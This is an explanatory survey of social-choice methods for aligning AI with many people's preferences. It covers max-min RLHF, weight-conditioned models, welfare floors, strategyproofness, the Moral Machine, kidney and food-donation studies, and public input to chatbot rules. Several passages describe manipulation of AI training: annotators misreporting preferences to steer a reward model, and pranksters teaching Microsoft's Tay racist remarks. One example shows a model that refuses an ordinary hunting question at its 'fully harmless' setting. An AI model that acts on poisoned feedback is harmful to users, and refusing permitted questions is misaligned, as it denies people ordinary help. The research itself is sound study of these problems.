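The method first uses an algorithm to sort annotators into groups by their choices and fit a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. In one experiment, the majority preferred text with a positive tone and the minority preferred concise text. Across tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both far weaker than today's models, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that win rates rose by more than 16% on average compared with ordinary RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off.

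One weakness of max-min is that reward models fitted to comparisons have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. Developers must therefore decide how to line up the groups' scales before using max-min. They must also set a minimum group size, since otherwise a handful of people with unusual tastes could determine the policy for everyone.

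### One model for every set of weights

Until recently, offering users a choice of weights often meant training a separate model for each setting or blending several models. Several newer methods train one model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's message. During training, they vary the percentages and reward the model according to the corresponding weighted sum. Their method, MAESTRO, also tracks which weights the model currently handles worst and trains it on those more often.

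Lee and colleagues trained a single LLaMA-2-7B model in about 9 hours on one graphics processor. Training eleven separate models, one for each setting they tested, took about 102 hours. The single model matched or beat the separate ones on most tasks. When asked which animals one could hunt for fun, it listed deer, ducks and other game at the fully helpful setting. At the evenly balanced setting, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. At the fully harmless setting, it refused to answer.

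He and colleagues also put the weights in the prompt, but they penalise the model if its average rewards stray too far from those weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty pushes the rewards towards 0.7 and 0.3, which makes sense only if the two reward scales are comparable. They measured success by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible rewards that a method's results match or beat. For humour and helpfulness, their model scored 14.2, compared with 6.8 for the best of three older methods. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it scored 10.2 against 9.3. As the weight on an objective rose, the balance of rewards always shifted towards that objective.

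Both sets of results rely mainly on reward models instead of human judges. Lee and colleagues checked theirs against reward models they had not used in training, and MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods. One older method did much worse on this test, which suggests it had learned to score well on particular reward models.

The scale of the rewards is still a problem here. Lee and colleagues use ranks when searching for weights on which the model does poorly, so that a reward with larger numbers won't dominate the search, but they train the model on the raw rewards. If the harmlessness model produced numbers twice as large, the instruction "50% harmless" would have a different effect on the trained model, though it would look the same to the user.

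### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

Another approach is to fix a set of weights but protect anyone who would do too badly under them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's *impact*, ψ, is a list of how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver on average than random choices would. Person n's welfare is then the weighted sum θₙ · ψ, where θₙ is the list of that person's weights.

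Training a neural network changes welfare in complicated ways, but in terms of impact everything is linear. The problem becomes

maximise Σ wₙ (θₙ · ψ), subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every n

where wₙ is the weight on person n's welfare and bₙ is the floor below which it must not fall. Computers solve problems of this kind efficiently. A floor of 0 means that nobody is worse off than if the AI had chosen at random, and developers can always meet it, if only by choosing at random. Higher floors may be impossible to meet for everyone. The highest floor that everyone can share gives the max-min solution.

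In an invented population, 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. Two types of question come up equally often, and each has two possible answers, X and Y.

| Question | Majority's gain from X over Y | Minority's gain from X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Type 2 | 1 | −3 |

The policy with the highest average welfare always answers X. Each member of the majority then gains 1.25 per question compared with choosing at random, and each member of the minority loses 1.25. With a floor of 0, the best policy still answers X to type 1 questions, but answers Y to type 2 questions five times out of six. The minority then breaks even, the majority gains 0.83, and average welfare falls only from 0.75 to 0.67. The floor protects the minority mostly on questions where the majority loses little as a result. Raising the floor as far as possible would give everyone 0.42, so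 the average would fall much further.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as extra weight for the people it protects. In this example, the floor acts as if the minority's total weight had risen from 0.20 to about 0.27 while the majority's stayed at 0.80. Developers who set floors are therefore still setting weights, but they can choose them by their consequences. People can discuss whether anyone should be worse off than under random choice more easily than whether a group's weight should be 0.20 or 0.27.

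The researchers tested their framework on choices people had made about kidney allocation, food donation, the Moral Machine experiment's trolley problems, and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 of the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. Maximising average welfare and ordinary RLHF each left some of these annotators worse off than random choice would have. Floors removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose.

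Most of this loss came from a few annotators at the floor. Removing one of them from the data would have let the policy move back towards what the other annotators wanted. A developer who cared only about the average would therefore have a reason to leave out the people the floor protects.

The guarantee also covers only each person's estimated preferences. The table shows how often the estimates correctly predicted choices that the researchers had held back. It also shows the average margin between the majority and minority on each question, and how much of the best possible average welfare is lost by following a randomly chosen person on each question. (Under that rule, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.)

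| Data | Correct predictions | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 88% | 66 points | 16% |
| Chatbot answers | 75% | 60 points | 26% |
| Food donation | 80% | 52 points | 31% |
| Moral Machine | 60% | 41 points | 42% |

The Moral Machine predictions were only slightly better than guessing, so a floor based on them might fail to protect many people. For chatbot answers, one prediction in four was wrong even with about 57 comparisons per person. A chatbot company would know much less about users who never label answers.

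Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

### Letting everyone choose for themselves

If each user sets their own weights for the objectives, nobody has to set them for everyone. This works well for grieving users, because the reply one user gets does little harm to anyone else.

This approach requires the AI to know what each user wants. Few people could say whether they would like their answers to be 60% or 70% helpful, and such percentages have no fixed meaning. One proposal, by He and colleagues, is to translate ordinary requests into weights. An AI could also learn from a user's past choices, though the error rates above suggest it would need many of them.

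*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, 2025) proposes a method that needs no information about individuals. It trains an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that each lead to a different policy. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

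An ensemble can represent the majority cycle in the 23-voter election, which no single reward model can. Four reward models are enough:

| Ranking | Share of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/23 |
| A, C, B | 6/23 |
| B, C, A | 11/23 |
| C, A, B | 4/23 |

A beats B in 12/23 of the ensemble, B beats C in 13/23 and C beats A in 15/23, just as among the voters. But B ranks first in 48% of the ensemble and only 39% of the voters' rankings, while C ranks first in 17% of the ensemble and 26% of the voters' rankings. Matching every pairwise vote does not guarantee that each answer appears as often as people would choose it.

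Someone also has to decide which user gets which policy. If the choice is random, the ensemble is a lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model can give each person the same average welfare as that lottery, or come arbitrarily close. An ensemble is therefore most useful if users can pick the policy that suits them.

Letting users choose their own weights causes problems when their choices affect other people. Lee and colleagues illustrate their "80% harmless" instruction with a user who asks how to make a bomb. This user could ask for 0% harmless instead, so the developer has to set a minimum that users can't change. The people a bomb might hurt have as much interest in that minimum as the user does.

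Less dramatic choices can also add up to something that nobody wants. Suppose ten people bargain with one another through AI assistants, and each can tell their assistant to bluff. Bluffing leaves its user 3 points better off and each of the other nine 0.5 points worse off. Each person does better by bluffing, whatever the others do. But if all ten bluff, each gains 3 points and loses 4.5. All of them would be better off if no assistant could bluff, even though each assistant does exactly what its user asked. To prevent bluffing, they would have to agree on a rule for everyone's assistant, which brings back the problem of combining their preferences.

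Other decisions can't be tailored to each person's preferences. The people in the kidney study disagreed about how much weight to give factors such as a patient's years of waiting and expected years of life gained. A hospital with one kidney can give it to only one patient, so it can't follow everyone's weights at once.

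## Can people change the outcome by misreporting what they want?

Under almost any voting rule, people can sometimes change the outcome by misreporting what they want. The Borda count elects C in the 23-voter election, where nine voters rank the answers B, C, A. If two of those nine report B, A, C instead, their favourite, B, wins.

Lying can also backfire. If the two voters who rank the answers C, B, A retaliate by reporting C, A, B, the totals become 24 for A, 23 for C and 22 for B. A wins, and all four liars get the answer they like least.

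Voters can also manipulate the other two rules. Instant runoff elects A, but if two of the nine B, C, A voters put C first, B drops out and C beats A by 15 to 8, which gives those two voters their second choice instead of their last. Ranked pairs elects B. If the two C, B, A voters instead rank A second and B last, A's margin over B grows from 1 to 5, which is more than B's margin of 3 over C. The rule then accepts C over A and A over B, skips B over C, and elects C, their favourite.

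### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that designing a better voting rule would not solve this problem. If a rule picks one winner from any possible set of rankings, at least three alternatives can win, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite of the possible winners. With only two alternatives, no voter can gain by misreporting under majority voting, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win.

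The theorem shows that under every other rule, there is at least one preference profile where some voter can gain by lying. It doesn't show that such profiles are common, or that voters would recognise one.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Any strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules in which only one voter's ballot matters and rules in which only two alternatives can win. If we also require that an alternative wins whenever everyone ranks it first, the rule must draw one ballot at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and select that ballot's top choice. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn.

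The maximal lottery is therefore open to manipulation. For the 23 voters, it selects A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Suppose one of the four voters who rank the answers C, A, B reports A, C, B instead. C's margin over A falls from 7 to 5, and the probabilities become 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9. The voter's favourite, C, is now more likely, and their least favourite, B, is less likely. Nash learning without a drift penalty is designed to reach the same lottery, so it can be manipulated in the same way.

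### Averages and medians

Ratings are easy to manipulate if developers average them. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, the honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, and the first annotator can lower the average by reporting 0. If developers use the median instead, the result stays at 6 despite this lie. Someone whose honest rating is below the median can't lower it by misreporting. They can only raise it, which moves it further from the rating they want.

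This protection holds only if each annotator wants the median to be close to their own honest rating. Annotators may care more about which reply wins. In the earlier example of three annotators grading two replies, the first reply won with a median of 4 against 2. But the annotator who graded the first reply 4 and the second 5 prefers the second, and can make it win by changing the 4 to a 0, which lowers the first reply's median to 1.

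### How one annotator can steer a model

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study training methods that estimate a separate reward function for each annotator and then combine them. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one of the paper's examples, with invented labels for the features, one annotator values only warmth and another values only detail. One reply scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail.

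| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | **1** | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, pretending to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| New total | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Annotator 1 gets the second reply by pretending to dislike what the other annotator values. The same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which helps whoever seems worst off. If annotator 2 valued both features equally and both annotators were honest, max-min would choose the first reply. If annotator 1 lied, the first reply would seem worthless to them, and max-min would choose the second.

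A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. One reply scores 0.99 on accuracy. Another scores 0.01 on rhyme and 1 on formality, which nobody cares about. The first reply is worth 0.99 in total and the second 0.01. If the eleventh annotator claims to care only about formality, with a weight of 1, the second reply appears to be worth 1 and wins. The eleventh annotator gains 0.01, while total welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

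This example follows the pattern of a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It works because one person can report a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would prevent this, but it would also discard real differences in how much people care.

### The price of honesty

A strategyproof method can't be manipulated by misreporting, but it may perform badly even when everyone is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare.

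In one example, 100 annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Choosing that answer would produce a total of 99, but drawing a ballot at random always picks somebody's favourite, which produces a total of about 1. Gibbard's theorem leaves few other rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. A rule that limits the choice to two answers could pick the shared second choice only if the rule's designer happened to include it before seeing anyone's preferences.

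To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the AI can raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. Their method then works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the plausible values allow.

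If the estimates were perfect, the AI would maximise each feature whose median weight was positive and minimise each feature whose median weight was negative. Annotators would in effect hold a separate majority vote on each feature, between "more" and "less", so exaggerating would achieve nothing. In practice, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so an annotator may still gain a little by lying. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so collecting four times as many halves it. The comparisons must also cover every kind of policy that a lie might produce.

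The assumption about features is demanding. It fails in the example with two replies, because more warmth means less detail.

The method is also guaranteed to approach the best possible welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but only if the median weight is close to the average weight. The paper's proof assumes this is true of any large group, but it may not be when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6. With this split, the AI would provide as much of the feature as it could, however many annotators there were, even though welfare would be higher without it.

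### Voting on one question at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in a different way. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, every question has two possible answers, and each person's welfare is an average over questions. They prove that letting people vote on each question separately is strategyproof under any rule where an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win. The overall method also respects unanimity if an answer that gets every vote always wins. Majority voting meets both conditions, and so does following a randomly chosen person on each question, which they call a *random dictatorship*.

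Every strategyproof method in this setting is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of possible AI behaviours and giving them their favourite from it. Other people's reports can change the menu, but the participant's own report can't, so lying can't get them anything they like more.

Random dictatorship ignores how much people care, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss of welfare has no limit. Suppose one person prefers answer X to answer Y by 10 units, and nine people prefer Y by 1 unit each. Total welfare is higher with X, but random dictatorship selects Y 90% of the time, so expected welfare is lower than if a coin toss decided.

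In their four datasets, however, the loss was never more than 42%. In the kidney and food donation data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed over how much each one mattered, so a randomly chosen person would usually make the same decision as the others. The loss was largest in the Moral Machine data, where people often also disagreed about which features were good.

### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

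Wojtowicz and colleagues also study ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. They assume that the training questions are representative of those the AI will face later. The trained model then gives each person the same average welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and copying their choice. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, RLHF is strategyproof. If each annotator also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, RLHF is equivalent to random dictatorship.

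The two papers define honesty differently, which is why this result seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an honest annotator follows their own Bradley-Terry model, so someone who slightly prefers an answer chooses it only slightly more than half the time. They can gain by choosing it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same weakness when honest annotators behave this way. Exaggerating always helps an annotator, and the benefit grows with the exaggeration. Annotators who already choose their preferred answer every time can't exaggerate any further.

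When three people compared a secular and a religious reply to a mourner, the religious reply rightly won, because persons 1 and 2 only slightly preferred the secular one and did not always choose it. If person 1 chooses the secular reply every time, that reply's share of comparisons rises from 41% to 54% and it wins. Developers could hardly call this cheating, since person 1 was told to pick the better reply and did so. But RLHF infers how strongly people feel from how inconsistently they choose, so everyone has a reason to hide their inconsistency.

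The strategyproofness result also assumes that the finished model chooses between two given answers, with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. But a chatbot chooses among many possible answers, and idealised RLHF with a small drift penalty makes it give the Borda winner nearly every time. Two of the 23 voters could therefore still change its usual answer from C to B by lying, even if all 23 chose with perfect consistency.

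### Making lies costly

Developers can also reduce lying by learning from choices that affect the people who make them. In an *assistance game*, an AI helps a person whose goals it has to learn from what the person does. When the AI serves only one person, that person benefits if it learns their true goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this may not hold when the AI serves several people.

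In one experiment, two simulated people each followed a path through a small grid, and a simulated robot inferred a single set of goals from both paths. The second person did best by taking the path they preferred when the two people's goals overlapped, but when the goals conflicted, they did better by taking a misleading path that pulled the robot's estimate towards their own goals, much as the annotator who reported 0 pulled down the average.

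Taking a misleading path hurts the person, however, if they have to live with its results. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate how much this helps prevent lying in a vote between three people over three options. The option with the most votes wins, ties are broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Lying can help you only when one of the other two people votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, whereas voting for your second choice makes it win. You gain by lying if your second choice is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true for a third of all possible utilities.

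Now suppose that voting for an option also gives you that option once, straight away. An honest vote is worth u₁ + 1/3, where u₁ is the value of your favourite, and a lie is worth 2u₂, where u₂ is the value of your second choice. Lying is then better than voting honestly for only a ninth of possible utilities, and for none of them if people care enough about the immediate results.

Paid annotators usually lose nothing by misreporting which reply they prefer, because somebody else will receive the replies. A user who chooses which of two replies to continue a conversation with has more reason to be honest, because a dishonest choice leaves them with the reply they like less. That loss is still small if the user cares more about how the chatbot will treat everyone else.

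### Changing the voters or the questions

Even under a strategyproof rule, people can change the outcome by changing who votes, what the voters value or which questions they are asked. Baum (2024) surveys ways of doing this in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

A system's designers can give a say only to people who already agree with them. They can word questions to get the answers they want, or combine the answers in a way that favours one side, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts. When several designs are ethically defensible, designers can pick the one that leads to the result they prefer. In RLHF, developers make similar choices when they hire annotators, write the annotators' instructions and select the answers to compare. Removing A from the 23 voters' options, for example, makes B win without anyone lying.

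Outsiders can change the result too, by hacking the system, keeping people from taking part or spreading propaganda. Baum's most extreme example is a country that kills the people whose values it dislikes, so that an AI designed to follow the values of everyone alive will follow that country's values. If AI systems ever get a say, somebody could change the outcome by making many copies of one.

Baum doesn't think all such influence is bad. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who could vote. Telling good influence from bad requires an ethical standard from outside the vote, because the influence affects the vote's result. Baum suggests that designers could combine social choice with some other ethical framework to limit the harm a manipulated vote could do.

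### How real is the threat?

Paid annotators could manipulate a model but usually have little motive to. OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for its early RLHF work, so each would have supplied about a fortieth of the data on average. But an annotator who wanted to steer the model would need to care how it behaves towards strangers and to guess what other annotators were choosing. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might misreport to reinforce political narratives they favour, but give no example. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to vote strategically when they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply. They add that developers often can't guarantee that voters lack this information, just as they can't rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure.

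The threat is more serious when anyone can take part. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the extreme content of the pranksters' messages and partly to their number. Tay's users knew they could influence it and had a motive to do so, although Tay didn't hold votes and so isn't a direct test of any voting rule.

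A median would have limited the effect of extreme messages, but not the effect of sending many messages. In the example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the annotator who wants a 3 can't move the median by lying. But if they open two more accounts and rate the answer 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3. Random dictatorship has the same problem, because each extra account adds another ballot to the draw. Conitzer and colleagues describe a separate requirement, *false-name-proofness*, under which nobody can gain by taking part more than once. A developer who invites the public to vote online must either use a rule that meets this requirement or check that each account belongs to a different person.

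## What happened when AI systems were built on people's votes?

Researchers have used people's votes to build systems that decide whom a self-driving car should hit, who should get a kidney, where surplus food should go and how a chatbot should behave. In almost every case, the researchers or the company chose the participants, the questions and the rule for combining the votes. No organisation promised in advance to follow the result.

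### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should sacrifice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million of these choices from 1.3 million people to build a system that could choose among any set of outcomes.

The researchers first fitted a model to each person's choices. Each model scored an outcome by a weighted sum of features, such as how many pregnant women, doctors or dogs were involved and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights into a single set. In a new dilemma, the system works out which preferences the averaged weights imply and applies a voting rule to them.

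The choice of voting rule makes no difference here. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never ranks an outcome lower for gaining support. The Borda count and the Copeland rule both qualify. But the rules agree only because averaging replaces 1.3 million people with copies of one typical voter who sometimes makes mistakes. The rules chose different winners in the 23-voter election because groups of voters had different rankings, and averaging removes those differences between groups.

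Noothigattu and colleagues measured the loss from averaging by comparing the system's choices with the Borda winner among a random sample of the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. For this test, they assumed that the individual models were right, although each was based on only about 14 choices. In a separate simulation with invented voters, the method found the correct winner 84% of the time with 30 choices per person and 92% of the time with 100.

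The system was a proof of concept. Its designers intended it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law didn't settle the matter. They conceded that visitors to the site may have been poorly informed, and that a car perhaps shouldn't consider people's gender or profession.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the averaging step. They imagine a population with two groups, each of which agrees internally on how to weight the features. If a minority makes up 30% of the population, one might expect it to win 30% of the disputes between the groups. It wins fewer, and its share falls as the groups' views diverge. Their model gives these figures:

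| Angle between the groups' weights | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|
| 30° (similar views) | 29.6% |
| 90° (unrelated views) | 25.8% |
| 150° (mostly opposed) | 12.5% |
| 180° (opposed on everything) | 0% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. When the groups' weights point in opposite directions, they partly cancel out, and the average points in the majority's direction.

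Those figures assume that both groups report their weights honestly. If both report strategically, the majority can always cancel the minority's influence. Suppose the 30% minority reports weights at right angles to the majority's, to shift the average as far as it can. The majority can then report weights 25° away from its own in the other direction, and the average will match what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. If their views are more than about 155° apart, no pair is stable, because one group always gains by changing its report.

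The model simplifies the Moral Machine system by giving everyone's weights the same overall size. In the original system, people who choose more consistently get larger weights. A minority whose members each choose very consistently could therefore win more disputes than the table suggests, while a minority with less consistent members could win fewer.

Feffer and colleagues also consider two replacements for the average. In their model, taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority a 30% chance of getting its way, but lets that one person decide how every car behaves. They think people with conflicting values may also need ways to debate and reconcile them.

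### Who should get the kidney?

A kidney exchange serves patients whose willing donors aren't a match for them. An algorithm arranges swaps so that as many patients as possible get a transplant. Sometimes several plans allow the same number of transplants and differ only in who gets one. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public how to break such ties.

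The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name characteristics that a policy on kidneys should and shouldn't consider. Age came up most often as something to consider, although the instructions had used it as an example. They kept the three most popular categories, which were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and whether they had had skin cancer, and another 289 people compared all 28 pairs. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness won 94% of comparisons. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6%.

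A Bradley-Terry model turned the comparisons into weights. Because everyone judged every pair, these weights ranked the patients in the same order as their Borda scores. The top patient got a weight of 1, the second 0.24 and the last 0.003. Noothigattu and colleagues object that such numbers don't measure value to society. If 90% of people would save a young patient over an old one, saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much.

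The objection matters little in practice when the weights are used to break ties. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993, the results of their simulations hardly changed. The objection would matter much more if the weights could justify a transplant for one favoured patient over transplants for two others. Freedman and colleagues ruled this out because they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

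The votes still made a large difference to some patients. In the simulations, the overall match rate was about 62% with or without the new tie-breaking rule, but under the new rule the most favoured type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

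Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants might not have been representative and had no expert advice, for example about the prospects of someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They wrote that a real process should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### Would people vote the same way next week?

Each participant in the kidney study was asked about each pair once. In two studies with 30 and 82 participants, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their characteristics appeared.

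When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals almost never changed their minds. On controversial questions, they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

These results suggest that most of the disagreement reflected real differences between people. On the most evenly divided question in the larger study, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, so two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. The figures for individual stability imply that one person asked the same question twice would give different answers only about a fifth of the time.

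Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a big vote. They matter more when a system learns a separate model of each person, as the Moral Machine system did, using about 14 choices per person. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions.

### Sharing out donated food

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing an algorithm with the people involved (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

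Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple as one) each helped build a model of their own views, making 23 models in all. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients and could also write an explicit scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the process, ten preferred the model that a computer had learned from their choices and five preferred the rule they had written. On new comparisons, the learned models predicted their owners' choices 83% of the time on average, ranging from 56% to 94%.

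The way the researchers asked people about their preferences could change the answers. One staff member wrote a scoring rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she chose between pairs of options, she gave more weight to travel time because the comparisons made her think of day-to-day operations. She chose the model based on these comparisons as the more realistic.

For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Unusually, the participants helped decide how much each vote should count. All but one thought the groups should have unequal influence, and on average they proposed giving 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three of the models represented staff, each staff member had more than eight times the influence of a donor.

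The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made:

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from voting. Choosing recipients at random spread donations more evenly than the algorithm did, with an index of 32, but ignored need. The researchers also didn't compare the Borda count with other rules, or the unequal votes with equal ones.

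Participants may be able to gain by misreporting their views, although Lee and colleagues consider this virtually impossible because one model votes on many unpredictable donations. An organisation's size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate barely change from one donation to the next, so a large food pantry would benefit on average from a model that favours large organisations.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for these people and the researchers thought they knew too little about how the charity operated. All but one of the participants were white. Nearly all participants welcomed the fact that the algorithm only made recommendations and an employee would make each decision. When the paper appeared, the charity had not yet put the system into use.

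*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems assembled from models contributed by different people could use a similar arrangement, with each model ranking the options and the Borda count combining the rankings. The researchers ran their own systems centrally and didn't test the idea.

### Asking the public about chatbots

Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a chatbot on a set of written principles, called a constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what those principles should be. They selected the participants to be representative in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes how participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements,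 then turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution.

The voting took place on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote. To find statements with support in every group, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 90% of one group and 30% of another agree with scores 0.27. One that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36, although average support is 60% in both cases. This works much like Nash welfare, and favours statements that no group dislikes.

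About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and showed similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias. Anthropic hadn't committed to using the result, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

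OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In early 2025 it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that August it published the results of a larger process in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings.

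An OpenAI reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average could mean that most people reject the Spec on a fifth of questions, or that a fifth of people reject it on most questions. Changing the Spec would satisfy nearly everyone only in the first case. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

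OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted proposed changes, rather than applying a voting rule to the rankings. The company reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It said that it was less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking parts of the Spec, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. One reason for OpenAI to keep control was that someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no cause to consider whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a large scale. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in such exercises.

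### How far do people disagree?

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Two public datasets give a better idea of what such a search leaves out.

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recorded about 8,000 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The top-ranked models differed depending on whose ratings the researchers counted. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing the sample, even if the voting rule and everyone's opinions stay the same.

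The Community Alignment dataset comes from the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues. In the part that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, the majority led by an average of 60 points, a split of about 80 to 20. Following the majority would therefore disappoint about one person in five on a typical question.

### Letting an AI argue for you

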